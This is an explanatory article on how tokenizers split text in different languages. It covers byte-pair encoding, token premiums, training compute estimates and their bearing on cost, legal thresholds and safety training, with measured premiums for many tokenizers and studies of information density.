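# How tokenization differs between languages, and what this means for compute thresholds, safety training and cost

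## What tokens, tokenizers and training compute are

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It works on numbers, so another program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into pieces from a fixed list and replaces each piece with its number on that list. The pieces are called tokens, and the list is the tokenizer's vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a few bytes. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, and the model's input and output then consist entirely of tokens from it.

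The same content can take very different numbers of tokens in different languages. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4 needs about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for its English version, and 2.6 times as many in Bulgarian. Providers usually charge by the token, a model can take in only so many tokens at once, and training on more tokens takes more computation. Tokenization can therefore change what users pay, how much text in their language a model learns from, and how soon a training run reaches the compute totals at which some laws begin to apply.

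### From letters to bytes

Most current tokenizers start from bytes. A byte is a group of eight bits and can take 256 values, far too few for the world's writing systems. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, has room for more than a million. UTF-8, the encoding behind almost every web page, therefore uses one to four bytes per character. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) sets out the rule, which depends only on the character's number. Numbers up to 127 take one byte and include the unaccented Latin letters, the digits and common punctuation. Numbers from 128 to 2,047 take two bytes and include accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic. Numbers from 2,048 to 65,535 take three bytes, and the rest take four.

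In Unicode, the characters of Malayalam, a language of southern India, begin at number 3,328, and those of the Ethiopic script, which is used to write Amharic, begin at 4,608. Both scripts therefore need three bytes per character. The Malayalam word for the language, മലയാളം, has six characters (counting a vowel sign and a final mark) and takes 18 bytes, while the English "Malayalam" takes nine. The Amharic word for Amharic, አማርኛ, has four characters and takes 12 bytes, while the English "Amharic" takes seven. Although an Ethiopic letter usually stands for a consonant and a vowel together, characters in both scripts take three bytes because of where Unicode happens to place them, not because of how much they express.

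### Byte-pair encoding

The usual way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a file compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to split words into smaller pieces, because translation programs of the time had fixed word lists and failed on any word outside them. BPE needs a sample of text and a target vocabulary size. It starts with single bytes, finds the most frequent adjacent pair, merges that pair into a new token throughout the text, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the target size.

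Sennrich and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a corpus of four distinct words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each English letter is one character and one byte, so the corpus starts as 79 one-letter tokens. If we leave out the end-of-word mark that their code adds and break ties by choosing the pair that comes first, the merges are as follows.

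| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token | Tokens in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 79 |
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | 70 |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | 61 |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo | 54 |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low | 47 |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne | 41 |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new | 35 |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest | 29 |

After seven merges, "low" and "newest" are single tokens, while "lower" still takes three (low, e, r) and "widest" takes four (w, i, d, est). To encode a new text, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "lowest" never occurred in the corpus, but the tokenizer encodes it as two tokens, "low" and "est".

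This toy tokenizer splits മലയാളം into 18 tokens, one for each byte. No merge applies, because none of those bytes ever appeared next to each other in the corpus. Real tokenizers fail in the same way when their builders leave a script out of the training text. *BHARATI* (2026), a project on tokenizers for Indian languages, had one version trained on text with no Malayalam, which used an average of 20.5 tokens per Malayalam word. Each token held about 0.4 characters, close to the third of a character expected when each letter takes three bytes and each byte becomes a token. After the developers added text in the missing languages, no language in the set needed more than 2.62 tokens per word.

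Vocabularies are large but finite. *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) lists about 130,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3, 200,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 250,000 for Google's Gemma. Every merge that joins two pieces of a Tamil word uses an entry that could have gone to an English or Russian piece. BPE fills the entries by frequency, so the mix of languages in the sample largely determines which languages get them.

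Before counting any pairs, most tokenizers split the text at spaces, and no merge may cross a split. This is meant to keep phrases like "the cat" from becoming single tokens, but the effect varies with how a language uses spaces. Liu and colleagues point out that German writes "spacesuit helmet" as one word, *Raumanzughelm*. The German word can in principle become one token, while the English phrase needs at least two. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a single token can span several words.

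The splitting rule can also cut inside words. A widely copied rule from OpenAI's GPT-2 treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In many South and Southeast Asian scripts, writers attach most vowels to a consonant as signs, which Unicode classes as marks, not letters. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) gives the example of the Nepali word for "Nepali". Three of its six characters are marks, and the rule breaks it into six pieces, while a rule that allows marks within words keeps it whole. Merges only join neighbours within a piece, so a text can never have fewer tokens than pieces, however much text the tokenizer is trained on. The paper puts this minimum for Nepali at 4.67 tokens per word under the letters-only rule and 1.14 under the wider one.

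### Token premium, byte premium and fertility

To compare languages one has to hold the content still, and researchers do this with parallel text, the same content translated into several languages. The token premium is the number of tokens in one language's version divided by the number in the English version. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, writes it as

P(language) = N(language) / N(English),

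where N is the token count under one and the same tokenizer. A premium of 2 means twice as many tokens for the same content. The premium belongs to a language and a tokenizer together, so a language has as many premiums as there are tokenizers. It can also drop below 1, as it does for Chinese under some Chinese developers' tokenizers.

A wordy translation can inflate the figure. Câmara found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15 for two Brazilian Portuguese versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights under the same tokenizer. Some older or local tokenizers also replace whole stretches of an unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" token, which makes the count misleadingly low because text is lost.

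The byte premium is the same ratio with bytes in place of tokens. *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024) splits it into the number of bytes per character and the number of characters a language needs for the same content. In Mandarin these offset each other, because each character takes three bytes but the language needs far fewer characters. In Georgian they don't, and the byte premium is 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. This matters whenever a developer reports the size of a training corpus in gigabytes.

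A simple identity connects the two premiums. The number of tokens in a text is its number of bytes divided by the average bytes per token, hence

token premium = byte premium × (bytes per English token / bytes per token in the other language).

If a language has a byte premium of 3 and its tokens hold twice as many bytes as English ones, its token premium is 1.5. A good vocabulary can therefore offset much of the inequality that UTF-8 creates. A tokenizer that performs no merges and passes single bytes to the model has one byte per token in every language, so the token premium equals the byte premium and the inequality remains.

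Fertility, the third measure, is the average number of tokens per word. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) computes it the usual way, dividing the number of tokens by the number of strings between spaces. Fertility works well for comparing two tokenizers on one language, but it misleads between languages because there is no accepted definition of a word that would make the denominators comparable. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) reject it for this reason in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*. English "ice cream" behaves like one word but contains a space, and Chinese doesn't put spaces between words. Their best example is from Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, which has a single word for "They wanted to catch a walrus". If a tokenizer cuts that word into six tokens and gives each of the six English words one token, fertility is 6 in Inuktitut and 1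 in English, even though both sentences take six tokens and the token premium is 1.

Regmi and colleagues therefore leave fertility undefined for Thai, Khmer, Burmese, Chinese and other languages written without spaces between words. Other papers use the terms more loosely. The "fertility ratios" in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) are token premiums in the sense used here, and other papers use the terms "parity ratio" or "tokenizer tax".

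### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and at that speed it performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week.

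Almost nobody counts the operations one by one. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A text that the model goes through twice counts twice. The formula goes back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, has a short derivation of the 6. For each token, every parameter multiplies one input, and the product goes into a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for the forward pass, which produces the prediction. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how a small change to each parameter would have altered the error. The computer has to do this for the inputs of each layer as well as for the parameters, so the backward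 pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, or four operations. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, after about 17 trillion tokens.

Generating text takes no backward pass, and its cost is about 2N operations per token.

Both estimates leave out the compute used by attention, the step in which a transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) compares each token with the ones before it. The compute this takes per token grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues drop this term because it is small when texts are short relative to the model's width, the number of values it keeps for each token. By their formulas, attention adds about 8% to the compute of a model 8,192 values wide that handles 8,192 tokens at a time. At around 98,000 tokens, attention in the same model takes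 as much compute as everything else combined. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), which evaluates methods of forecasting how models improve with scale, keeps the factor of 6 and also counts attention.

Leaving out attention underestimates compute for languages with high premiums. When a document takes three times as many tokens, the main part of the compute triples, but the attention part grows about ninefold, because three times as many tokens each have three times as many predecessors. The difference is small for short texts but can be considerable for long documents.

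### How much content a token carries

Suppose an English text holds I bits of information, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the tokenizer turns the text into T tokens, each token holds I/T bits on average. A faithful translation holds about the same amount of information, but with a token premium of P it becomes P × T tokens, which hold about I/(P × T) bits each. Training takes 6N operations per token whatever the token contains. At a premium of 3, each token therefore holds about a third as much information as in English, and the same amount of compute covers about a third as much content.

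The relation is only as accurate as the assumption that both versions hold the same information, and it describes an average. Within a text, information can be spread very unevenly. When a tokenizer falls back to bytes, every Malayalam character begins with the same byte, its second byte can take only two values, and its third contains nearly all the information that distinguishes it from other characters. The model still performs the full 2N or 6N operations for each of the three bytes. A third as much content per operation also does not necessarily mean a third as much learning, because the additional computation might itself help the model learn, and only experiments can show whether it does.

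The effect of a premium on a training run depends on what the developer holds fixed. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters, an English corpus has 100 billion tokens, and a language has a premium of 3.

| Case | Tokens processed | Training compute | Content, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 |
| Premium of 3, same text | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | 1 |
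| Premium of 3, same token budget | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1/3 |

When the text is fixed, a higher premium raises compute without changing the content. This case fits a low-resource language, one with little digital text, where a developer may well use every page available. It also fits a user who wants a particular contract summarised. When the token budget is fixed, a higher premium means that the same compute covers less content. This is closer to the case of a language with more text than a single training run can use, or of a developer who has decided in advance how many tokens each language will get.

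Studies of tokenizers differ in whether they hold the text or the training compute fixed, often without drawing attention to it. Arnett and colleagues assume a fixed body of text when they write that compression determines the cost of training. Liu and colleagues compare models at equal training compute, so their more efficient tokenizer lets a model of the same size train on more text. Regmi and colleagues compare both ways, at equal compute and on equal bytes of text. A tokenizer can look better in one kind of comparison than in the other, so a result from one does not necessarily hold in the other.

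### Pretraining and safety training

Pretraining has traditionally used most of the operations in C = 6ND. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and habits of expression. Drawing on earlier experiments, Câmara argues that a model gains nearly all its knowledge during pretraining, and that later training on small sets of examples mostly teaches it a format for its answers.

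Later training includes fine-tuning, in which the model continues to learn from selected examples, such as questions with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training pushes it towards the kind they prefer. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and took 14% in the largest case they knew of. Their figures are from 2024, before long reinforcement-learning runs became a regular part of building reasoning models, so the share is probably higher now.

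The tokenizer stays the same throughout because the model has learned what each numbered token stands for, and a new vocabulary would mean retraining it. Developers who want to adapt an existing model to another language can add tokens to the vocabulary instead. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a model whose developers kept the existing tokens and added 32,000 for Indian languages.

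Safety training happens in this later phase. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals or safe answers, or reward it for declining, until it declines similar requests that were not in its training data. They do most of this training in a few languages, so how a model responds to a harmful request in Malayalam or Amharic depends largely on cross-lingual transfer, in which something learned in one language carries over to another.

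## Token counts for the same text in different languages

If a developer has published a tokenizer, anyone can count the tokens in a parallel text on a laptop, without a model, and get the same number. Studies therefore disagree because they use different texts, tokenizers and denominators.

### The counts of 2023

Much of the later work follows the design of *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. Petrov and colleagues ran 17 tokenizers, counting near-identical ones once, on FLORES-200, a set of about 2,000 Wikipedia sentences translated by people into 200 languages. Under GPT-4's tokenizer, Shan, a language of Myanmar, had the highest premium, at 15.05 times the English token count. One Shan word for "you", made up of a consonant and three marks, takes nine tokens. Even Portuguese, which had one of the lowest premiums in the set, was at 1.48. Premiums were higher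 under GPT-2's older tokenizer, at 18.76 for Shan and 5.51 for Bulgarian, which is about twice the Bulgarian premium under GPT-4's.

Tokenizers for multilingual models came much closer to parity. Meta's translation model NLLB, trained on the same 200 languages, needed only 1.94 times as many tokens for Shan as for English. MuRIL, a model for English and 16 Indian languages, had premiums of 1.06 for Tamil and 1.18 for Malayalam. All five of the broadly multilingual tokenizers still had a premium above 2.5 for at least one language.

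Tokenizers without a learned vocabulary didn't produce parity either. ByT5, a model that reads single bytes, needed 3.94 times as many tokens for Shan as for English but only 0.87 times as many for Yue Chinese (Cantonese), so Shan took about 4.5 times as many tokens as Cantonese. Because each token is one byte, these ratios to English are byte premiums, which compare the number of bytes needed to encode the same text in different languages.

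### Premiums in late 2026

Newer vocabularies have lowered most premiums, some by a lot. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) used FLORES-200 to test nine tokenizers on 25 Indian language-script combinations. The table gives some of the premiums. Sarvam is an Indian developer whose models target Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
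| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 4.41 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 4.48 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 3.00 | 1.82 | 1.53 |

The models in the table are older, but newer models still use two of their tokenizers. OpenAI's software assigns GPT-4o's tokenizer to GPT-5, and Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the same vocabulary and merges as DeepSeek-V3.

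Hindi's premium fell by two thirds between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Malayalam's by more than three quarters. Odia remained at 5.01, almost three times Bengali's. Santali, which has its own script, Ol Chiki, even got slightly worse. Sarvam-30B stays at or below 2.5 for every language in the set, so none of these scripts has to be expensive. (A low count doesn't mean that the pieces are meaningful ones. On Hindi and Marathi words that linguists had divided into their meaningful parts, no tokenizer placed more than 35% of its cuts inside words at a boundary between parts.)

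The same study also compared different scripts for the same language. It used Dakshina, a collection of Wikipedia text in 12 South Asian languages that native speakers had also typed out in Latin letters, with about 10,000 passages per language. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the Latin version needed 0.25 to 0.53 times as many tokens as the native script. With GPT-4o's, the two counts were close for most of the languages. With Sarvam-30B's, ten of the eleven Indian languages took 9% to 37% more tokens in Latin letters. The words are the same in both versions, so most of the extra tokens GPT-4's tokenizer used for Hindi or Telugu came from how it handled the script, and people who typed Hindi in Latin letters avoided most of them.

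Token counts for African languages depend even more on the tokenizer. Câmara counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers. Amharic had a premium of 9.99 under GPT-4's tokenizer and 6.76 under GPT-4o's, which dates from 2024 and was the newest commercial tokenizer in the study. *The African Language Tax* (2026) includes later tokenizers and reports an Amharic premium of 2.47 under Google's Gemma 4 and 3.05 under Meta's Llama 4, compared with 7.36 under GPT-4o's. A developer who moved an Amharic service from GPT-4's tokenizer to Gemma 4's would need about a quarter as many tokens for the same text.

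Gemma 4, Llama 4 and Sarvam-30B, which all have downloadable weights, encode some of the worst-served languages far more efficiently than GPT-4o's tokenizer does. This undercuts a conclusion in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, which suggests that commercial providers had put much more of their vocabulary into languages other than English than the makers of open-weight models had. The paper found that Bengali had a premium of 1.56 under GPT-4o's tokenizer but about 4.5 under those of two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The gap was real for those models, but it doesn't apply to all open-weight models.

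Languages with plenty of text online can also need more tokens than English. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations, using seven tokenizers of widely used models. French needed from 1.31 times as many tokens as English with the French developer Mistral's tokenizer to 1.58 times as many with Llama 3's. For Simplified Chinese, the ratio ranged from 0.95 with DeepSeek's tokenizer to 1.40 with Mistral's, and was lower than for French with six of the seven. The median ratio across the 124 non-English versions was between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Khmer, the language of Cambodia, had a ratio of 2.43 with Gemma 3's tokenizer and 14.32 with Mistral's.

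The widest recent survey, *The Tokenizer Tax* (September 2026), covers about 200 languages. It comes from the Coalition for Language Equity in AI Research (CLEAR), which LILT's *Introducing CLEAR* (2026) describes as an interdisciplinary group that wants AI systems to represent neglected languages better. With one model's tokenizer, the language that needed the most tokens took up to 17 times as many as the language that needed the fewest. In one example, the same sentence takes 13 tokens in English, 26 in Malayalam and 78 in Amharic. Malayalam's ratio of 2 to English and Amharic's ratio of 6 are roughly in line with the averages that other studies found for GPT-4o's tokenizer.

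News reports differ on CLEAR's range of token counts for the 20 languages most used online. *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 that summarises reporting by the magazine Rest of World, gives a spread of 1.5 to 5 times, while other coverage puts the maximum at 3.1. Until these figures are checked against the underlying table, the safer reading is that even these widely used languages differ severalfold under some tokenizers.

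The figure of 17 is also not evidence that the gap between languages has widened since Petrov and colleagues found 15. A spread compares the language that needs the most tokens with the one that needs the fewest, which need not be English. Maxima also depend heavily on a few languages, such as Shan and Santali. The median better reflects what has changed for most languages. For the languages of India, it fell from about 5 with GPT-4's tokenizer to below 2 with GPT-4o's.

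CLEAR found that script can matter as much as the number of speakers. Asturian, a small language of northern Spain, needs relatively few tokens because it shares the Latin alphabet and much of its vocabulary with larger Romance languages. But the Latin alphabet alone doesn't guarantee a low token count. Yoruba also uses it, yet had the highest premium under GPT-4o's tokenizer in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, ahead of Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Arabic. Mizo, another language written in Latin letters, has a premium that stays near 2 whatever the tokenizer.

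### Dividing by the tokenizer's own English count

A tokenizer's premium for a language is its token count in that language divided by its count for the same text in English, so a tokenizer can have a lower premium because it uses more tokens for English. Arimbur and colleagues show this with two of Sarvam's tokenizers. The older Sarvam-1 has a Hindi premium of 1.14, lower than Sarvam-30B's 1.31, but it needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does. When they divided both Hindi counts by GPT-4o's English count instead, each came to 1.33, which means the two tokenizers use about the same number of tokens for Hindi.

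Dividing a Hindi text's token count by the same tokenizer's count for the English version shows how a Hindi speaker's token use compares with that of an English speaker using the same model. Comparing two tokenizers on the same language requires the raw counts or a common denominator.

This problem affects one of Câmara's main findings. Tucano, a Brazilian tokenizer with a vocabulary built from Portuguese, had lower premiums than all six global tokenizers for 11 of 13 Latin-script languages of the Global South, and Câmara concludes that it is cheaper for them. For Guarani, a language of Paraguay, the premium was 1.61, against 2.11 under GPT-4o's tokenizer. But Tucano's premium for Portuguese was 0.64, which means it used 56% more tokens for English than for Portuguese. That inflated English count is the denominator of every Tucano premium.

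For Tucano to use fewer tokens than GPT-4o's tokenizer in Guarani, its English count could be at most 31% higher, because the Guarani premiums are 1.61 for Tucano and 2.11 for GPT-4o's tokenizer (2.11 / 1.61 = 1.31). The Portuguese premiums are 0.64 and 1.15, so Tucano would need at most 1.31 × 0.64 / 1.15 = 0.73 times as many tokens for Portuguese as GPT-4o's tokenizer, a reduction of 27%. That is a lot to expect, since a tokenizer with 131,072 entries that Serval built specially for French and English reduced the French count by about 13%. Tucano's advantage in Guarani is probably much smaller than one would infer from the premiums, and there may be none.

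### Anthropic's new tokenizer

Anthropic changed the tokenizer of its Claude models in 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April. The change raised token counts but lowered premiums. Anthropic said that the new tokenizer improved how the model processes text, and that the same input could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison measured 1.46 times as many tokens for the model's system prompt and 1.08 times as many for a 30-page PDF.

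When Claude Sonnet 5 followed in June, Willison counted the tokens in three versions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (*What's new in Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026). The premiums in the last two columns are calculated from those counts.

| Version | Tokens, Sonnet 4.6 | Tokens, Sonnet 5 | Change | Old premium | New premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,356 | 3,341 | +42% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
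| Spanish | 3,572 | 4,747 | +33% | 1.52 | 1.42 |
| Chinese | 3,334 | 3,360 | +1% | 1.42 | 1.01 |

At the same list price per token, a Spanish text cost a third more than before. The Spanish premium still fell by about 6%, because the cost of English text rose by a larger proportion. The Chinese premium fell from 1.42 to almost exactly 1, but the Chinese token count hardly changed, so Chinese users paid about the same as before despite the large drop in their premium.

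Anthropic's general estimate of about 30% more tokens for Sonnet 5 also doesn't reflect the difference between languages. It is too low for the English text and far too high for the Chinese text.

One declaration is a small sample, but Serval found the same pattern in news. Anthropic doesn't publish its tokenizer, so Serval sent 7,991 sentences one at a time to the company's free token-counting service and subtracted the seven tokens that the service adds to each. Claude's premium for French was 1.45, down from about 1.57 with the older Haiku 4.5. But Claude used 84,000 tokens for the English text, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other six tokenizers, and 122,000 for the French text, compared with 71,000 for Mistral's. Claude therefore needs nearly 50% more tokens than DeepSeek for the same French text, even though DeepSeek's premium is higher, at 1.55.

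Chinese had a premium of 1.15 in Serval's count, not 1.01. Parity on the declaration thus didn't carry over to news.

### Counting by the character

Some comparisons divide tokens by characters because this works on any text, without translations. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation in 30 languages, includes a supplementary measure of tokenizer efficiency. According to Serval, the paper reports it as cost per character. Such figures are suitable for comparing two tokenizers on one language, but they aren't premiums, because languages need different numbers of characters for the same content.

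Chinese is the extreme case. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* reports a premium of 0.34 for Simplified Chinese with CANINE, a model that treats each character as one token, so the Chinese sentences have about a third as many characters as the English ones. GPT-4's tokenizer had a premium of 1.91 for the same sentences, so it used 1.91 / 0.34, or 5.6, times as many tokens per character as in English. Using this per-character ratio to estimate the relative cost of Chinese text would overstate it nearly threefold.

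With French the error goes the other way. Serval splits the premium into two factors,

token premium = (characters in French / characters in English) × (tokens per character in French / tokens per character in English).

The French translations have 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, and GPT-4o's tokenizer uses 1.15 times as many tokens per character for French. Together these give the premium of 1.36, meaning the French text takes 1.36 times as many tokens. Comparing only tokens per character would miss more than half of the extra tokens. Serval warns against reading the two factors as causes, since a tokenizer can give a long French string a single token and the 1.18 ratio is specific to these news translations.

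### Unknown tokens

Some tokenizers, including Tucano, replace text they can't represent with an "unknown" token. Câmara found that Tucano did this to up to half of the text in some non-Latin scripts, and left those results out.

Excluding languages that a tokenizer can't represent is right, but it biases comparisons between tokenizers. Petrov and colleagues excluded a language from a tokenizer's results if the tokenizer failed to recognise more than 10% of the characters. This removed 42% of the languages for FlanT5, a Google model. Its premiums for the rest ranged from 1.37 to 3.41, while those of GPT-4's tokenizer reached 15. FlanT5's range was narrower because the hardest languages were missing. For nearly every language that both could represent, FlanT5 had the higher premium.

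### Translations and test files

The FLORES-200 documentation says that translators worked on several languages from a Spanish, French, Russian or Modern Standard Arabic version instead of the English original, but it doesn't list those languages. Arimbur and colleagues mention this but didn't check which Indian languages it affects. Each additional translation step can lengthen a text or drop detail, and the resulting change in token count is then attributed to the tokenizer.

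In Serval's news set, the English text is always the original. Translators often spell out what an original leaves implicit, which may raise premiums a little. Arimbur and colleagues also used 13,732 social media posts originally written in Hinglish (Hindi in Latin letters, mixed with English) and translated into English. The premium under GPT-4o's tokenizer was a modest 1.28. The Hinglish posts had 8% more words than their translations, so tokenization explains only part of that premium.

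The premium for a language can vary considerably between texts, even with the same tokenizer. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Wolof's premium is 1.62 on news and 1.77 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while Yoruba's is 2.37 on programming lessons and 3.14 on the declaration. Bengali's premium varies less, at 1.56, 1.69 and 1.72 on three different texts. The studies' margins of error are narrower than the gaps for Wolof and Yoruba, and those from Arimbur and colleagues are at most 0.13 on either side of a premium. But these margins only account for chance in which sentences were included in one test set, not for differences between kinds of text, such as legal language and programming lessons. For a language like Yoruba, even the first decimal of a premium is therefore uncertain unless the kind of text is known.

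Token counts can also depend on how a file stores accented letters. Under GPT-4's tokenizer, Vietnamese had a premium of 2.45 on FLORES-200 but 4.45 in Câmara's count on the declaration. The premium in Câmara's count was between 3.56 and 4.45 under five tokenizers but 1.47 under Qwen 2.5's. Unicode can store a letter such as ế as one character or as a plain e followed by two marks, and the two forms look the same on screen. Qwen's tokenizer converts the second form to the first before splitting the text. The most likely explanation is that the Vietnamese file stores its marks separately, which makes the other tokenizers split words into many more pieces. Serval converted all texts to the one-character form before counting. Câmara didn't report doing so, and names Vietnamese, at 3.56 under GPT-4o's tokenizer, as one of the languages that the newer vocabularies still tokenize inefficiently.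 Most of that premium would probably disappear if the declaration were saved in the one-character form.

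## Information per character, byte and second across languages

Some of a language's token premium could come from the language itself, if its speakers need more text to express the same content. Researchers have looked for such differences by counting syllables, words, characters and bytes, which don't depend on a model's tokenizer.

### Surprisal

Information theory measures the information in a word by how unexpected the word is. If a predictor, human or machine, gives a word the probability p in its context, the word's surprisal is

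surprisal = −log₂ p bits.

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits, and one that was certain has 0 bits. The information in a text is the sum of its words' surprisals.

The number of bits in a text depends on the predictor used to measure it. Suppose a page in a picture book reads "the cat, the dog, the cat, the bird". A predictor that uses only how often each word occurs on the page gives "the" a probability of 1/2, "cat" 1/4, and "dog" and "bird" 1/8 each, so the page contains 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 + 3 = 14 bits. If the predictor also uses the fact that every other word is "the", each "the" adds no bits. It gives "cat", "dog" and "bird" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the total falls to 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. A predictor that is better at English than Amharic will therefore overestimate the information in Amharic text.

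Language models that predict text better don't always model human readers better. Surprisal helps predict how long people take to read words in 11 languages, but larger language models predict reading times less accurately, according to *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026), which reviews this research.

### Bits per second in speech

Speakers can make up for syllables that carry little information by talking faster. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) measured how much speakers do this in 17 languages from nine families in Europe and Asia. They recorded 170 native speakers reading translations of the same 15 short texts aloud, about 240,000 syllables in all. They calculated speech rate by dividing the number of syllables by the reading time, excluding pauses longer than 150 milliseconds.

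For each language, the researchers used a separate collection of written text to calculate information per syllable, measured as the average surprisal of a syllable given the syllable before it in the same word. This was 4.8 bits in Basque, equivalent to choosing among about 28 equally likely syllables, and 8.0 bits in Vietnamese, equivalent to choosing among 256. Speakers of languages with more information per syllable tended to talk more slowly (correlation −0.71). Language Magazine quotes co-author Dan Dediu as saying that Japanese and Spanish speakers produce about one and a half times as many syllables per second as Vietnamese and Thai speakers.

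Multiplying bits per syllable by syllables per second gave an average of 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10, or 13.0% of the average. For syllables per second, the standard deviation was 17.3% of the average. The information rates are therefore similar but not equal, and some of the remaining variation is between speakers of the same language. In the study's statistical model, the spread between speakers was about 9% of the average for both measures. The spread between languages was about 13% for syllables per second and 8% for bits per second, a reduction of about 40%.

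The figure of 39 bits depends on the predictor, which used only the previous syllable and never one from an earlier word. A listener who follows the whole sentence can predict much more, so the actual rate is probably lower, perhaps by different amounts in different languages. The speakers also read prepared texts rather than talking freely, and the sample has no languages native to Africa or the Americas.

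Language models have no equivalent of talking faster, since they perform about the same number of operations for every token.

### Words in 998 languages

A much larger study, *Human Languages with Greater Information Density Increase Communication Speed* (Aceves and Evans, 2021 preprint; article published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), compared written translations in 998 languages from 101 families. The translations came from 18 collections of parallel text, including Bibles, film subtitles, TED talks and United Nations documents. For each translation, Aceves and Evans built a Huffman code, which gives common words short strings of 0s and 1s and rare words longer ones. They then divided the length of the encoded text by the length of the encoded English version. The fewer bits a language needed, the denser they considered it.

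They found that information density varied widely between languages, and a language that was dense in one kind of text was usually dense in others. They also compared the running times of audio Bibles in 265 languages, one recording per language, and found that recordings in denser languages were shorter. Each percentage point fewer bits was associated with 0.84 percentage points less running time (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.19).

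Aceves and Evans contrast this with earlier speech studies, including one by Coupé and colleagues, which found little connection between density and speed. But if readers in every language read the same number of Huffman bits per second, a text with 10% fewer bits would take 10% less time. The slope would then be 1, which is within the interval. The audio Bibles are therefore compatible with a constant rate, and the number of bits that the Huffman code assigns to the same content varies between languages.

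Those bits are a questionable measure of information, because the code depends only on how often each word occurs. The picture-book page takes 14 bits in English but 6 in Russian, where it is just four nouns because Russian has no articles. By this measure, Russian would be more than twice as dense, even though "the" added no information for the English reader.

The density measure is close to a word count. Koplenig (2024), in *Corpus size strongly matters when analysing word frequency distributions*, reanalysed 828 New Testament translations and found a correlation of −0.92 between density and the number of words. Lupyan, Contreras Kallens and Dale (2024) reply in *Information density as a predictor of communication dynamics* that this makes sense, because each word conveys less if a language needs more words for the same message. Their reply is fair where the translations are complete,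 but the number of words also depends on where a language puts spaces. Inuktitut, for example, can write as one word what English writes as six.

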